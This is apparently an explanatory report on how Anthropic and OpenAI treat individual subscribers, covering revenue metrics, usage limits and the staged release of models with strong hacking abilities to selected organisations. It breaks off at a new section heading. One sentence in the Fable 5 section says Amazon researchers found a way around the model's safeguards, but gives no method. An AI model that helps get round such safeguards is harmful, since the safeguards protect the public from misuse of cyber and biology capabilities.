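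The $2.4 billion that Anthropic reports as the cost of serving customers excludes the cloud fees and the cost of free users' requests. Anthropic's margin on paying customers therefore looks very good, but some of the cost of attracting those customers is recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of the year is more likely Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries, because it exceeds the company's total compute spending for that period. Sacra puts compute and infrastructure spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. After the cost of serving customers, about $6.5 billion of that remains for research and free access together. About 54 million people paying $20 a month could have covered that amount, rather than the 81 million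 needed to cover $9.7 billion, but 54 million is still more than Anthropic's reported number of customers.

Investors in software companies often look first at net revenue retention. This is the amount that a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then, with those who left counted as zero. Suppose a hundred firms paid Anthropic $1 million in total last year, ten have since left, and the other ninety now pay $9 million. Retention would be 900%, about what Anthropic reported for September 2026. For most software companies, 120% would be a good result.

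Anthropic leaves Pro and Max subscribers out of this figure on the grounds that fixed-price subscriptions don't show the growth and shrinkage it is meant to measure. That is fair, since a subscriber who stays on the $20 plan counts as 100% however much more they use Claude, and one who cancels counts as zero. But leaving them out also raises the result. If the calculation for the hundred firms had also included individuals paying $200,000, of which $160,000 remained a year later, retention would fall to about 760%. More importantly for individuals, nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them cancel. A rise in cancellations after a change in usage limits would be the clearest sign that the change had hurt people, and it wouldn't appear in the published figures.

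GeekPark found that Anthropic's prospectus, which is more than 300 pages long, also gives no count of daily, monthly or subscribing users. The closest figure is Sacra's 40 million smaller customers, which includes both people and companies. The number of subscribers can't be worked out from revenue either, because subscriptions of $3.7 billion a quarter could come from 62 million people paying $20 a month or 12 million paying $100. OpenAI, by contrast, regularly announces how many people use ChatGPT each week. Anthropic's page of highlights for investors begins with revenue and the number of customers worth at least $100,000.

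These omissions are good evidence that individuals contribute little to the case for buying Anthropic's shares, but much weaker evidence of how the company treats individual customers. GeekPark takes the omissions as proof of what Anthropic values, reasoning that a company reports the numbers it cares about. But a prospectus is written for investors, and the number of people using Claude doesn't help them much in judging a company that earns most of its revenue from metered use. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid comparison with ChatGPT's billion users.

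### Individuals as a way into firms

Anthropic describes a larger role for individual users than their share of revenue suggests. It says Claude has spread largely without a sales campaign, through software developers and "prosumers", its term for individuals who subscribe to AI tools for knowledge work, such as researchers, analysts and writers. These users, it says, start using Claude on their own and then persuade colleagues and managers to adopt it.

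Developers matter most in this account because they understand technical tools and their employers trust their judgement. A programmer might pay $20 a month to use Claude Code on a personal project, then recommend it at work. The employer buys a few Enterprise seats, more teams join, and within a year the firm may be using Claude Code across its whole software operation and paying by the token. Without that recommendation, a salesperson would have had to find the firm, arrange meetings and persuade the same programmer.

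Anthropic says this has let it grow with a smaller sales team than similar large technology companies have needed. In September 2026 it had about 5,300 employees, and its revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million. The cloud marketplaces also help keep the sales team small, so revenue per employee doesn't measure only individual users' contribution.

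The same logic applies to free access. Anthropic offers it largely to build awareness and habits and to reach people who do knowledge work outside organisations, hoping they will eventually pay. It warns investors that they may not, and that the free version may draw people away from paid plans. OpenAI can now show ads to people who never upgrade, but Anthropic has no advertising business and gives no sign of planning one. It makes money from free users only if they subscribe or help to bring in an employer.

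This makes Anthropic vulnerable to companies that are better at attracting individuals. In its list of risks, it warns that rivals with stronger consumer businesses, more users and better-known brands may put more effort into selling to companies. If their apps won over individuals, these rivals would capture what Anthropic calls the starting point of its enterprise adoption. Such rivals include OpenAI, whose managers expect familiarity with ChatGPT to help them sell to companies, and Google, which can put its Gemini models into Gmail and Android phones. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its large customers began with an employee's personal account, so the size of this risk is unknown.

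### Neglect or dependence

GeekPark concludes that individual users will become less and less of a priority for Anthropic. It has good evidence for part of that conclusion. Anthropic states that its research priorities, product plans and marketing teams all centre on business use, and that customers want more compute than it has. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has changed usage limits and model capabilities before and may do so again, and that some changes led to accusations that it had misled customers.

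GeekPark's main argument about money is weaker. It contrasts individuals on a flat fee with business users of Claude Code who spend 20 times as much, but the prospectus figure compares two groups of employees on the Claude Enterprise plan. In the third quarter, those who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the heaviest 5% of those who did cost about 20 times that, or up to $1,500. An individual who pays $200 a month for Max brings in more than twice as much as the average employee in the first group. If Anthropic allocated compute purely by revenue, it would put that subscriber ahead of many employees of large firms, although the subscriber may also use far more tokens.

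Some of the frustration that GeekPark describes has a separate cause. Its readers are in mainland China, where Claude users complain of strict controls and closed accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude there and blocks connections from regions it doesn't serve. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts believe that many of these customers were practising distillation, which means querying a model a huge number of times and training another model on its answers. Anthropic therefore has a reason to police accounts strictly, regardless of its view of individual users, and honest users can be affected too.

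Other evidence suggests that Anthropic depends on individual users. Subscriptions made up a larger share of revenue in the third quarter than in the first half, although business seats may explain some of the rise. In September Anthropic began merging its chat app with Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, and gave the combined version to individual subscribers on Pro and Max first. This suggests that the company does not see them only as a drain on its compute.

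Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on extra compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. This spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching charitable donations were the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Growth had already slowed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The extra compute didn't serve only individuals, and Anthropic has not explained how it divides capacity between them and businesses. But without it, subscribers would have been competing with companies for fewer processors, which would have affected their usage limits.

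Anthropic's legal form adds little protection for individual users. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Users are presumably among the people affected, but Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with substantial holdings can sue over that balance. A subscriber who thinks a new limit is unfair therefore has no claim on that basis.

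Anthropic depends on individual users whose opinions might influence what an employer buys, and its definition of a prosumer describes exactly those people. A programmer with a personal subscription is valuable to the company even if it loses money on the subscription. A retired teacher who uses the free version to plan a garden costs about as much to serve as any other light user but will probably never bring in a corporate contract, so the teacher has more reason than the programmer to worry about a shortage of compute.

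The programmer's position could weaken as well. About half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Once a firm has a contract, Anthropic can sell more there through the firm's own accounts and no longer needs an enthusiastic employee to introduce it. Individuals will still be useful for reaching the many smaller firms that have yet to buy, and for keeping rivals from reaching them first.

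## Usage limits on flat-price subscriptions

The prices of the main individual plans barely changed in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro still cost $20 a month, and plans for heavier users cost $100 or $200. Usage limits changed much more often, mostly for agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Date | Provider | Change for subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Anthropic | Adds a weekly limit to the existing five-hour limit |
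| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic | Doubles the five-hour limit in Claude Code |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic | Raises Claude Code's weekly limit by 50% for a limited time |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic | Postpones a separate metered allowance for automated use |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Removes the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI | Restores the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers |
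| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI | Stops selling the $200 plan to new subscribers for a time |
| 14 September 2026 | Anthropic | Makes a 25% increase in the weekly limit permanent |
| December 2026 | OpenAI | Merges the limits of ChatGPT and Codex |

### Why a flat price fails when agents do the work

A restaurant can sell an all-you-can-eat lunch at one price because even its hungriest customer eats only a few times as much as the average. Chatbot use was limited in a similar way when a person had to type each question and read each answer. An agent can work through the night, and one person can run several at once. If each request to GPT-6 Astra costs 16.5 cents at list prices, a job that takes an agent 100 requests uses $16.50 worth, most of a month's fee on the $20 plan.

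Suppose 100 subscribers pay $20 each, for a total of $2,000. Ninety chat occasionally and cost $5 each to serve, or $450 in all. The other ten run agents and cost $200 each, or $2,000 in all. The provider spends $2,450 and loses $450, although nine in ten of its customers are profitable.

Raising the fee to $24.50 would cover the loss if everyone stayed, but light users have the most reason to leave. If 30 of them cancelled, the remaining 70 subscribers would still cost $2,300 to serve, so the fee would have to rise to almost $33. More light users would then cancel. Economists call this adverse selection. It also affects health insurers, who lose healthy customers when they raise premiums to pay for sick ones.

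The provider can instead cap the heavy users at $100 of compute each. Their cost falls to $1,000, total spending falls to $1,450, and the provider gains $550 with the fee still at $20. The cap doesn't affect the light users, and the heavy users still get compute that costs five times what they pay. The remaining option is to remove the expensive kind of use from the subscription and charge for it by the token.

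### Anthropic's weekly limits and the plan for automated use

*Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes two separate limits on Claude Code. One applies to a five-hour window that opens with the subscriber's first message, and it restricts short bursts of work. The other is weekly and restricts heavy use day after day. A subscriber who reaches either limit has to stop or pay extra.

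Anthropic loosened both limits in May 2026. The weekly increase was a promotion that applied only to Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It covered individual subscribers and companies with fixed-price seats, but not free users or companies whose Enterprise seats were billed by use. Anthropic extended the promotion four times. When it announced the fourth extension on 18 August, it hoped to make the higher limit permanent but warned that strong demand might leave it short of capacity in the coming weeks.

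The permanent increase was half as large as the promotional one. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported that it would start on 14 September. It gave people who subscribed in April a weekly limit a quarter higher than the one they had signed up for, but people who subscribed in June and had only known the promotional limit got a sixth less.

Anthropic's plan for automated use would have changed much more. The company had stopped supporting outside agent tools, such as OpenClaw, on its paid plans. In May it announced that it would support them again but meter them separately, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, whose code editor can run Claude Code, told its users that from 15 June, chatting with Claude and using Claude Code directly would still count towards the normal limits. Work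 run through another company's tool or an unattended script would draw on a new monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Subscribers who used up the credit would have to pay API rates to continue.

Suppose a heavy user on the $200 plan ran automated jobs worth $1,000 a month at API prices and stayed within the plan's limits. Under the new rules, the credit would have covered the first $200, and the user would have owed another $800.

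The change never took effect. On 15 June, the day it was due, Anthropic told subscribers that nothing would change for now. By October it had introduced a milder arrangement, described in its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans can claim API credit equal to their plan's price each month and spend it on apps and agents they build themselves. Their plan's normal limits are unchanged. Pro subscribers, who would have received $20 a month under the June plan, get no credit.

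At the end of October Anthropic also dropped the five-hour limit for subscribers on its $200 plan who verify their accounts. It renamed the plan from Max 20x to Ultra and left the weekly allowance as it was, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic now lists that allowance as ten times Pro's. The old name presumably referred to the five-hour limit, so a buyer who took "20x" to mean twenty times Pro's weekly allowance would have got half that.

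### OpenAI's five-hour limit and the merged allowance

Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, already shared one usage allowance when OpenAI removed the five-hour limit on both. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus* reports that OpenAI removed the limit on 13 July and restored it on 25 August. In between, Plus subscribers had only a weekly limit and could use all of it in a day.

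Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, gave two reasons for bringing the limit back, Android Authority reported. It would help casual users, who often used up their week's allowance by accident and were then confused, and it would help OpenAI manage its computing resources. A provider needs enough processors for its busiest hour, so it needs far more if thousands of subscribers use up a week's allowance on Monday afternoon than if they spread the same work over seven days.

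OpenAI's five-hour limit also returned for standard seats on its Business plan, according to spwa4's Hacker News post *OpenAI brings back 5 hour limit for plus and business standard users*. This is one user's account, but it fits with Anthropic's promotion, which treated companies with fixed-price seats like individuals. Providers limit customers who pay a flat price, whether individuals or companies, and don't have the same reason to limit those who pay by the token.

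OpenAI changed the limits again in the autumn. Until then, subscribers who had used up their Codex limit could still discuss the same program with ChatGPT's Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, because chat had a separate limit. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, pointed out that this would end in December. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Codex and the Thinking models now share one token allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Instant chat, the quick mode for everyday questions, doesn't count towards it. Subscribers who run out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits.

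Token counts track cost much better than message counts do. A one-line question and a request to rebuild a large program each count as one message, but the second can use thousands of times as many tokens. OpenAI had already switched Codex to token-based pricing in April.

OpenAI expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than before. Subscribers who never used Codex could gain if part of its old allowance is now available for demanding chats, while those who regularly used up both limits will lose if the new allowance is smaller than the old ones combined. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the new allowance, so subscribers can only find out by using it. In TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, Eric Hal Schwartz expected plenty of paying customers to be unhappy with the change.

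### How business demand tightens the limits

The example of the 100 subscribers uses the price the provider pays for compute, which is right when the provider has spare processors. When it doesn't, subscriptions carry an opportunity cost, as Sora's free videos did. If compute bought for $100 could earn about $200 from business customers, using it for subscribers effectively costs the provider about $200.

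If heavy users are capped at $100 of compute each, the 100 subscribers pay $2,000 in total and use compute that costs the provider $1,450. The provider makes $550, but it could have sold the same compute to companies for $2,900, $900 more than the subscribers pay. If compute were plentiful, the provider could raise the cap to $155 and still break even. When business customers are waiting, it has to lower the cap to $55 to earn as much from subscribers as it would from companies, even though the subscribers' behavior and the fee haven't changed.

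The ratio of 2 comes from Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its spending on compute and infrastructure. This is an average, and the return on the last unit of compute could be higher or lower. At three in the morning some processors may be idle, and letting a subscriber use them costs the provider almost nothing. On a busy afternoon the last unit could earn much more than twice its cost, because Anthropic's average includes research computing, which brings in no immediate revenue. Limits that reset every five hours suit this pattern because they push some use out of the busiest period.

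The clearest case of a compute shortage affecting individual users came in September, when OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it added capacity, a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its available compute had already grown 9.5-fold since 2023 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Sottiaux said that this plan strained OpenAI's systems the most and that the company wanted to take the smallest step that would keep access as wide as possible (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra*). The API, the $20 plan and the $8 plan stayed open.

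The pause fits the opportunity-cost argument, because OpenAI turned away flat-price customers while it kept selling by the token. But the pause would have made sense even without business customers. OpenAI sells the $200 plan as 20 times the Plus allowance, so the capacity that one such subscriber could use would serve 20 Plus subscribers using their full allowance, who would pay $400 in total.

Anthropic's subscribers had higher limits in the third quarter than in the spring, while its business sales were growing fastest. This was partly because Anthropic paid heavily for extra short-term compute. It was also competing for programmers. Axios reported that Anthropic's critics were threatening to move to Codex in May, and that OpenAI was courting them. A provider short of compute has a reason to tighten limits, but it has to weigh that against losing the programmers who bring in their employers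 as customers.

### What a $200 plan is worth at API prices

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, tried to measure how much use a subscription allows. According to TechSpot, it ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until they hit their weekly limits, then priced the same tokens at standard API rates. Morales (2026) reports in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* that a $200 ChatGPT plan yielded up to $14,000 of use a month and a $200 Claude plan about $8,000. The usual rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

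DSHR's Blog (2026) concluded from these figures that the subsidy could be as high as 70 times the fee at OpenAI and 40 times at Anthropic, but conceded that the figures don't show what the tokens cost to generate. The actual subsidy is almost certainly much smaller.

List prices include a large margin. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving each dollar of sales, so tokens that sell for $8,000 cost it roughly $1,200 to produce, and probably less, because companies pay more per token than subscribers do. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance would therefore cost Anthropic about six times the fee, not 40 times. But if companies were waiting to buy the same tokens, Anthropic would be giving up closer to $8,000, less any discounts. The list price is therefore a better estimate of the revenue a provider gives up when compute is scarce than of what it spends.

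The estimates also reflect maximum use, which few people reach. SemiAnalysis ran its agents until the plan cut them off, while most subscribers have weeks in which they barely open the app. Whether a plan makes money depends on average use, and tbreak points out that light users are unlikely to be a problem for providers.

The value of a subscription's allowance at API prices falls when those prices fall, even if the subscriber gets just as much done. *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026), by the consultancy FinOps LLM, calculates this value from Codex's logs, which record how much of the weekly allowance each request uses. If requests that would cost $20 through the API use 30% of a week's allowance, the whole week is worth about $67. That was the typical value of a Plus week after August 2026, compared with $115 before. The allowance itself had probably not shrunk, since Codex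 had moved from GPT-5.5, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, to a newer model at $2 and $10.

FinOps LLM measured only the $20 ChatGPT plan and multiplied the result by 20 to estimate the $200 plan. If the $200 plan really gives 20 times as much, that implies about $5,800 a month, well below $14,000. FinOps LLM's estimate for the $200 Claude plan is about $1,860 a week, or roughly $8,000 a month, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate.

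A subscriber also does not gain $14,000 in consumer surplus. Someone who had to pay API prices would use far less and choose a cheaper model for most tasks. Subscribers let an agent try the same task five times because the extra attempts cost them nothing.

### Heavy users, light users and business customers

Even with those corrections, heavy subscribers have had a very good deal. The people who complain most about limits are mostly those who cost the provider more than they pay. One commenter under spwa4's post argued that the $20 plan was never meant for serious work and that users should treat it as a trial.

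Light users may gain when providers cap heavy ones. In the example, the cap saves the provider $1,000, which it could use to lower the fee, improve the model that everyone uses or keep answers fast at busy times. The provider could also keep the money, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing hard for subscribers, so at least some of the savings probably benefit subscribers. Light users also avoid the price increases that unlimited heavy use would cause.

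Business customers have paid more than individuals for similar use. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, worked out that since April 2026 large companies on Enterprise plans have paid the equivalent of the API list price for Codex and Claude Code. An employee who uses Claude Code all day can therefore cost up to about $1,500 a month, while a freelancer doing the same on a subscription pays $200. SemiAnalysis estimated Meta's spending at close to $50,000 a year per employee at list prices.

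Many firms have responded by giving staff token budgets, and some have moved work to cheaper models. That could free some compute for subscribers, but perhaps not soon. SemiAnalysis estimated that the biggest 10% of customers provided most API revenue and were very unlikely to cut back in 2026.

### Limits that subscribers can't predict

A subscriber can be worse off when usage limits become unpredictable, even if the price and the average allowance stay the same. Suppose a freelance programmer needs ten hours of agent time a week to meet a client's deadlines. One plan provides exactly ten hours. Another costs the same but provides either five or fifteen hours each week, with equal chance. On the second plan, the programmer misses a deadline in about half the weeks, and the spare hours in the other weeks don't make up for it.

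In late November OpenAI told Codex subscribers that some GPT-6.2 requests had "used less of your allowance than intended" and that they might now reach their limits sooner. Gupta (2026) reported in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the four-sentence email gave no figures. The merged allowance arrived a few days later. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes a subscriber who had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, and reports that the correction makes subscribers use their allowance up to 40% faster. If so, the same plan covers up to 29% less work. OpenAI may well have been correcting a real mistake, but subscribers who had planned a month's work around the old count had no way to know it was wrong.

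OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes reset everyone's limits early, which gives free extra use to people who have run out but can upset the plans of those who have been saving their allowance. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collected comments from one week in August, including one from a user who had saved most of a week's allowance when an unexpected reset made the saving pointless. The user called their own complaint "slightly entitled". Another user thought the $20 plan's value was "insane". The comments come from programmers' forums, so they are weak evidence of how many subscribers mind.

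Some of OpenAI's rules reduce the problem. It now gives some subscribers a free reset that they can save for later, although it expires. It also sells instant resets, but only to selected personal accounts. Subscribers can check how much of their allowance remains in the app's settings, but only as of that day. Anthropic reserves the right on its pricing page to change prices and plans at its discretion.

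Paying by the token reduces this uncertainty, because providers publish their prices and customers can set their own spending limits. But someone who uses the full allowance of a $200 monthly plan would pay thousands of dollars for the same use at per-token prices.

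## The strongest models go to selected organisations first

A provider can make individuals wait for a model as well as limit how much they use it. Individuals used to get new models as soon as anyone else. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced all of ChatGPT's older models at once, as Futurism reported. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and began offering it to both $20 subscribers and business customers, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free vs Plus vs Pro*. That year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI also each gave a stronger model to selected organisations first.

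### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic did not plan to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which selected organisations would instead use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The 11 named partners were nine technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

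Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On 9 June, 63 days after the 7 April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone with a paid plan or an API account could use. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so individuals had waited longer than 63 days. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

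Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 on the day Fable 5 came out, at the same price. It was the same underlying model as Fable 5, but without some of the safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems checked each request and sent any about cybersecurity, and most about biology or chemistry, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A novelist might never have noticed, but a biology student would have got the older model for most questions about their subject.

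Customers who paid by the token had full use of Fable 5 from the first day. Subscribers had it at no extra charge only until 22 June. After that, they would have to pay by use until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to their plans.

This arrangement lasted three days. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. On 26 June the government approved a set of American organisations, which then regained access to Mythos 5. Individuals got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

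### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in early August because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had them. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

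Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the general version on 3 September to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to subscribers and API customers "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced security features for a smaller group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but OpenAI would not name the companies.

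Some individuals waited only a day for Astra, but the rollout was gradual and others waited longer. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that Sottiaux wrote on 4 September that the model had reached the $20 Plus plan. Altman called the rollout "messy". OpenAI gave paying users a free usage reset for each day they went without Astra, and nobody could get the model sooner by buying credits. Subscribers could use Astra within their existing allowance, while API customers paid the same price per token as for Fable 5.

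The public version helps to review and repair code but refuses more advanced security work. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but using it in ordinary chat requires a plan costing at least $100. Free users did not get it, and OpenAI left open whether they ever would, according to it-daily.

| Release | Selected organisations | Individuals | Wait | What individuals did not get |
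|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | None | A more powerful Pro version, on the $20 plan |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days | Help from the new model with cybersecurity and most biology and chemistry |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the suspension | 26 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 5 days | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September 2026 | 1 day or more | Advanced security work and, on the $20 plan, use in ordinary chat |

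### Were the delays for security or for sales?

Both companies explained the early access mainly as a way to protect software. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. If a phone maker finds a flaw before criminals do, it can send a repair to every phone. If both get the model on the same day, the criminals may attack before the repair is ready or before people have installed it. OpenAI argued in August that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also said it needed time to build safeguards for a public version.

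These reasons would be weak if Mythos Preview were only slightly better at hacking than models already on sale. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests that mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

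Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025, but Anthropic's free credits had paid for far more searching. AI tools had already checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and its maintainers found only one minor flaw with Mythos Preview. Even so, a large gain in exploiting flaws is enough to justify some delay, because attackers could more easily use flaws they already know about.

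On the commercial reading, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to reward customers whose business they wanted, gain publicity, or save scarce compute for those who pay most. Some critics saw Mythos Preview mainly as publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one sceptic who complained that outsiders could not test the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". The UK government's AI Security Institute did test it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it a step up from earlier models, so the publicity had some basis in fact.

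Anthropic's list of partners is consistent with both a security motive and a commercial one. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the software on most people's phones and computers, and the Linux Foundation supports free software that much of the internet runs on. Repairing this software protects many people who have never paid Anthropic. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and JPMorganChase is a bank that any provider would want as a customer. A list of the organisations Anthropic turned away would be more useful, because refusing a large customer with no important software to protect would support the security explanation. OpenAI kept its testers' names secret, so outsiders cannot examine its choices in this way.

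Payment is a better test of whether Anthropic was selling early access. It gave away the first $100 million of use, which doesn't look like selling access. At Anthropic's average cost of about 15 cents per dollar of sales, that use would have cost it around $15 million to provide. A free trial can still win customers, and the partners' spending on Claude after the credits ran out would show whether this one did. The later prices also suggest that Anthropic wasn't selling exclusivity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as the public Fable 5.2.

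The gap has also closed, as the security explanation would lead us to expect. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September and is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 apart from its safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. The same is true of the 5.2 versions. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. If Anthropic used early access mainly to please large customers, it would have a reason to hold back the general model each time, but it has stopped doing so.

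Security is a poor explanation for other early access to the models. Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 before its launch to update a huge codebase, and the trading firm IMC tested it on trading analysis. Astra's early testers included Jane Street, another trading firm, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers. Software companies often let customers try a product before launch, because customers find faults and their praise helps to sell it. But a trading firm that tests a model on trading isn't repairing anyone's software, and it gets a head start on people who trade for themselves.

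Security also doesn't explain why Anthropic gave Fable 5 to API customers without a time limit but planned to take it away from subscribers after two weeks, since a criminal can open an API account as easily as a subscription. Anthropic said it expected very high demand that would be hard to predict, so the likely reason is that compute was scarce and Anthropic could earn more from it by serving customers who pay by the token. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that the two-week limit became untenable once OpenAI offered a comparable model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 July Anthropic made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive individual plans.

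OpenAI's one-day gap is too short for organisations to find and fix many flaws and distribute the fixes, so security does not justify it either. An OpenAI spokesperson gave limited compute as one reason for the staged release and described Astra as a very large model. Security better justifies the weeks when OpenAI held Astra back from everyone and earned nothing from it, and the restrictions that remained on the model's hacking abilities.

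Even a provider that cared only about security would probably admit organisations before individuals, because it costs money to check who a customer is and what they want to do. If each check cost $2,000 in staff time, an organisation spending $1 million a year with the provider would cover it in less than a day, while a subscriber paying $20 a month would need more than eight years. The June suspension was an extreme case of the same problem, since Anthropic had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users.

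### What a head start is worth

Suppose a small software firm and a freelance programmer compete for the same jobs, each worth $5,000. A job takes ten working days with the old model and five with the new one. If only the firm has the new model for nine weeks, it can finish nine jobs while the freelancer finishes four or five. Before the cost of the model, the head start is worth about $22,500 to the firm, or about $500 per working day.

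The freelancer's losses can grow faster than the delay in access. Few clients would change programmers over a one-day delay, but over nine weeks some will notice that the firm is faster and move to it. Because switching takes effort, they may stay there even after the freelancer gets the new model.

The length of the gap also matters because new models soon replace old ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. If a new model came out every 84 days and individuals waited 63 days for each one, they would have the newest model a quarter of the time. With a one-day wait they would have it nearly all the time, and with a wait of 84 days or more they would never have it.

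Individuals also lose less when they can buy something nearly as good from another provider. GPT-5.5 went on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was about four months behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's measure, but that covers hacking, which most people do not need. Someone who used AI to write reports probably lost much less during those weeks than a freelance security researcher competing with firms that had a better tool for finding flaws.

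Defenders, however, need a fairly long head start, because repairs take weeks to write and distribute. A longer delay to a whole model therefore helps them more, but it also puts individuals at a greater disadvantage. Restricting only the dangerous abilities, as Anthropic has done since June and OpenAI did with Astra, avoids much of this conflict because most people get the new model quickly while defenders keep their advantage. People who never use AI also benefit, since their phones and browsers become safer.

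This solution leaves out individuals who need the restricted abilities for their work. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which offers security professionals three levels of access. A freelance researcher may qualify but has to apply and wait for approval, while a large firm can have its own staff handle the application.

For most other individuals, the price of their plan now matters more than the release date. Some employees of large companies get new models later than individuals do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Fable 5.2 stays off on Enterprise plans until an administrator turns it on, though companies already using a Fable model get it automatically after seven days. Individuals paying $100 a month could use it without an administrator's approval, for up to half of their weekly limit. Apart from temporary launch offers, subscribers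 on the $20 plan pay extra for every use of a Fable model, and free users cannot use one.

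## One-dollar AI contracts with US federal agencies

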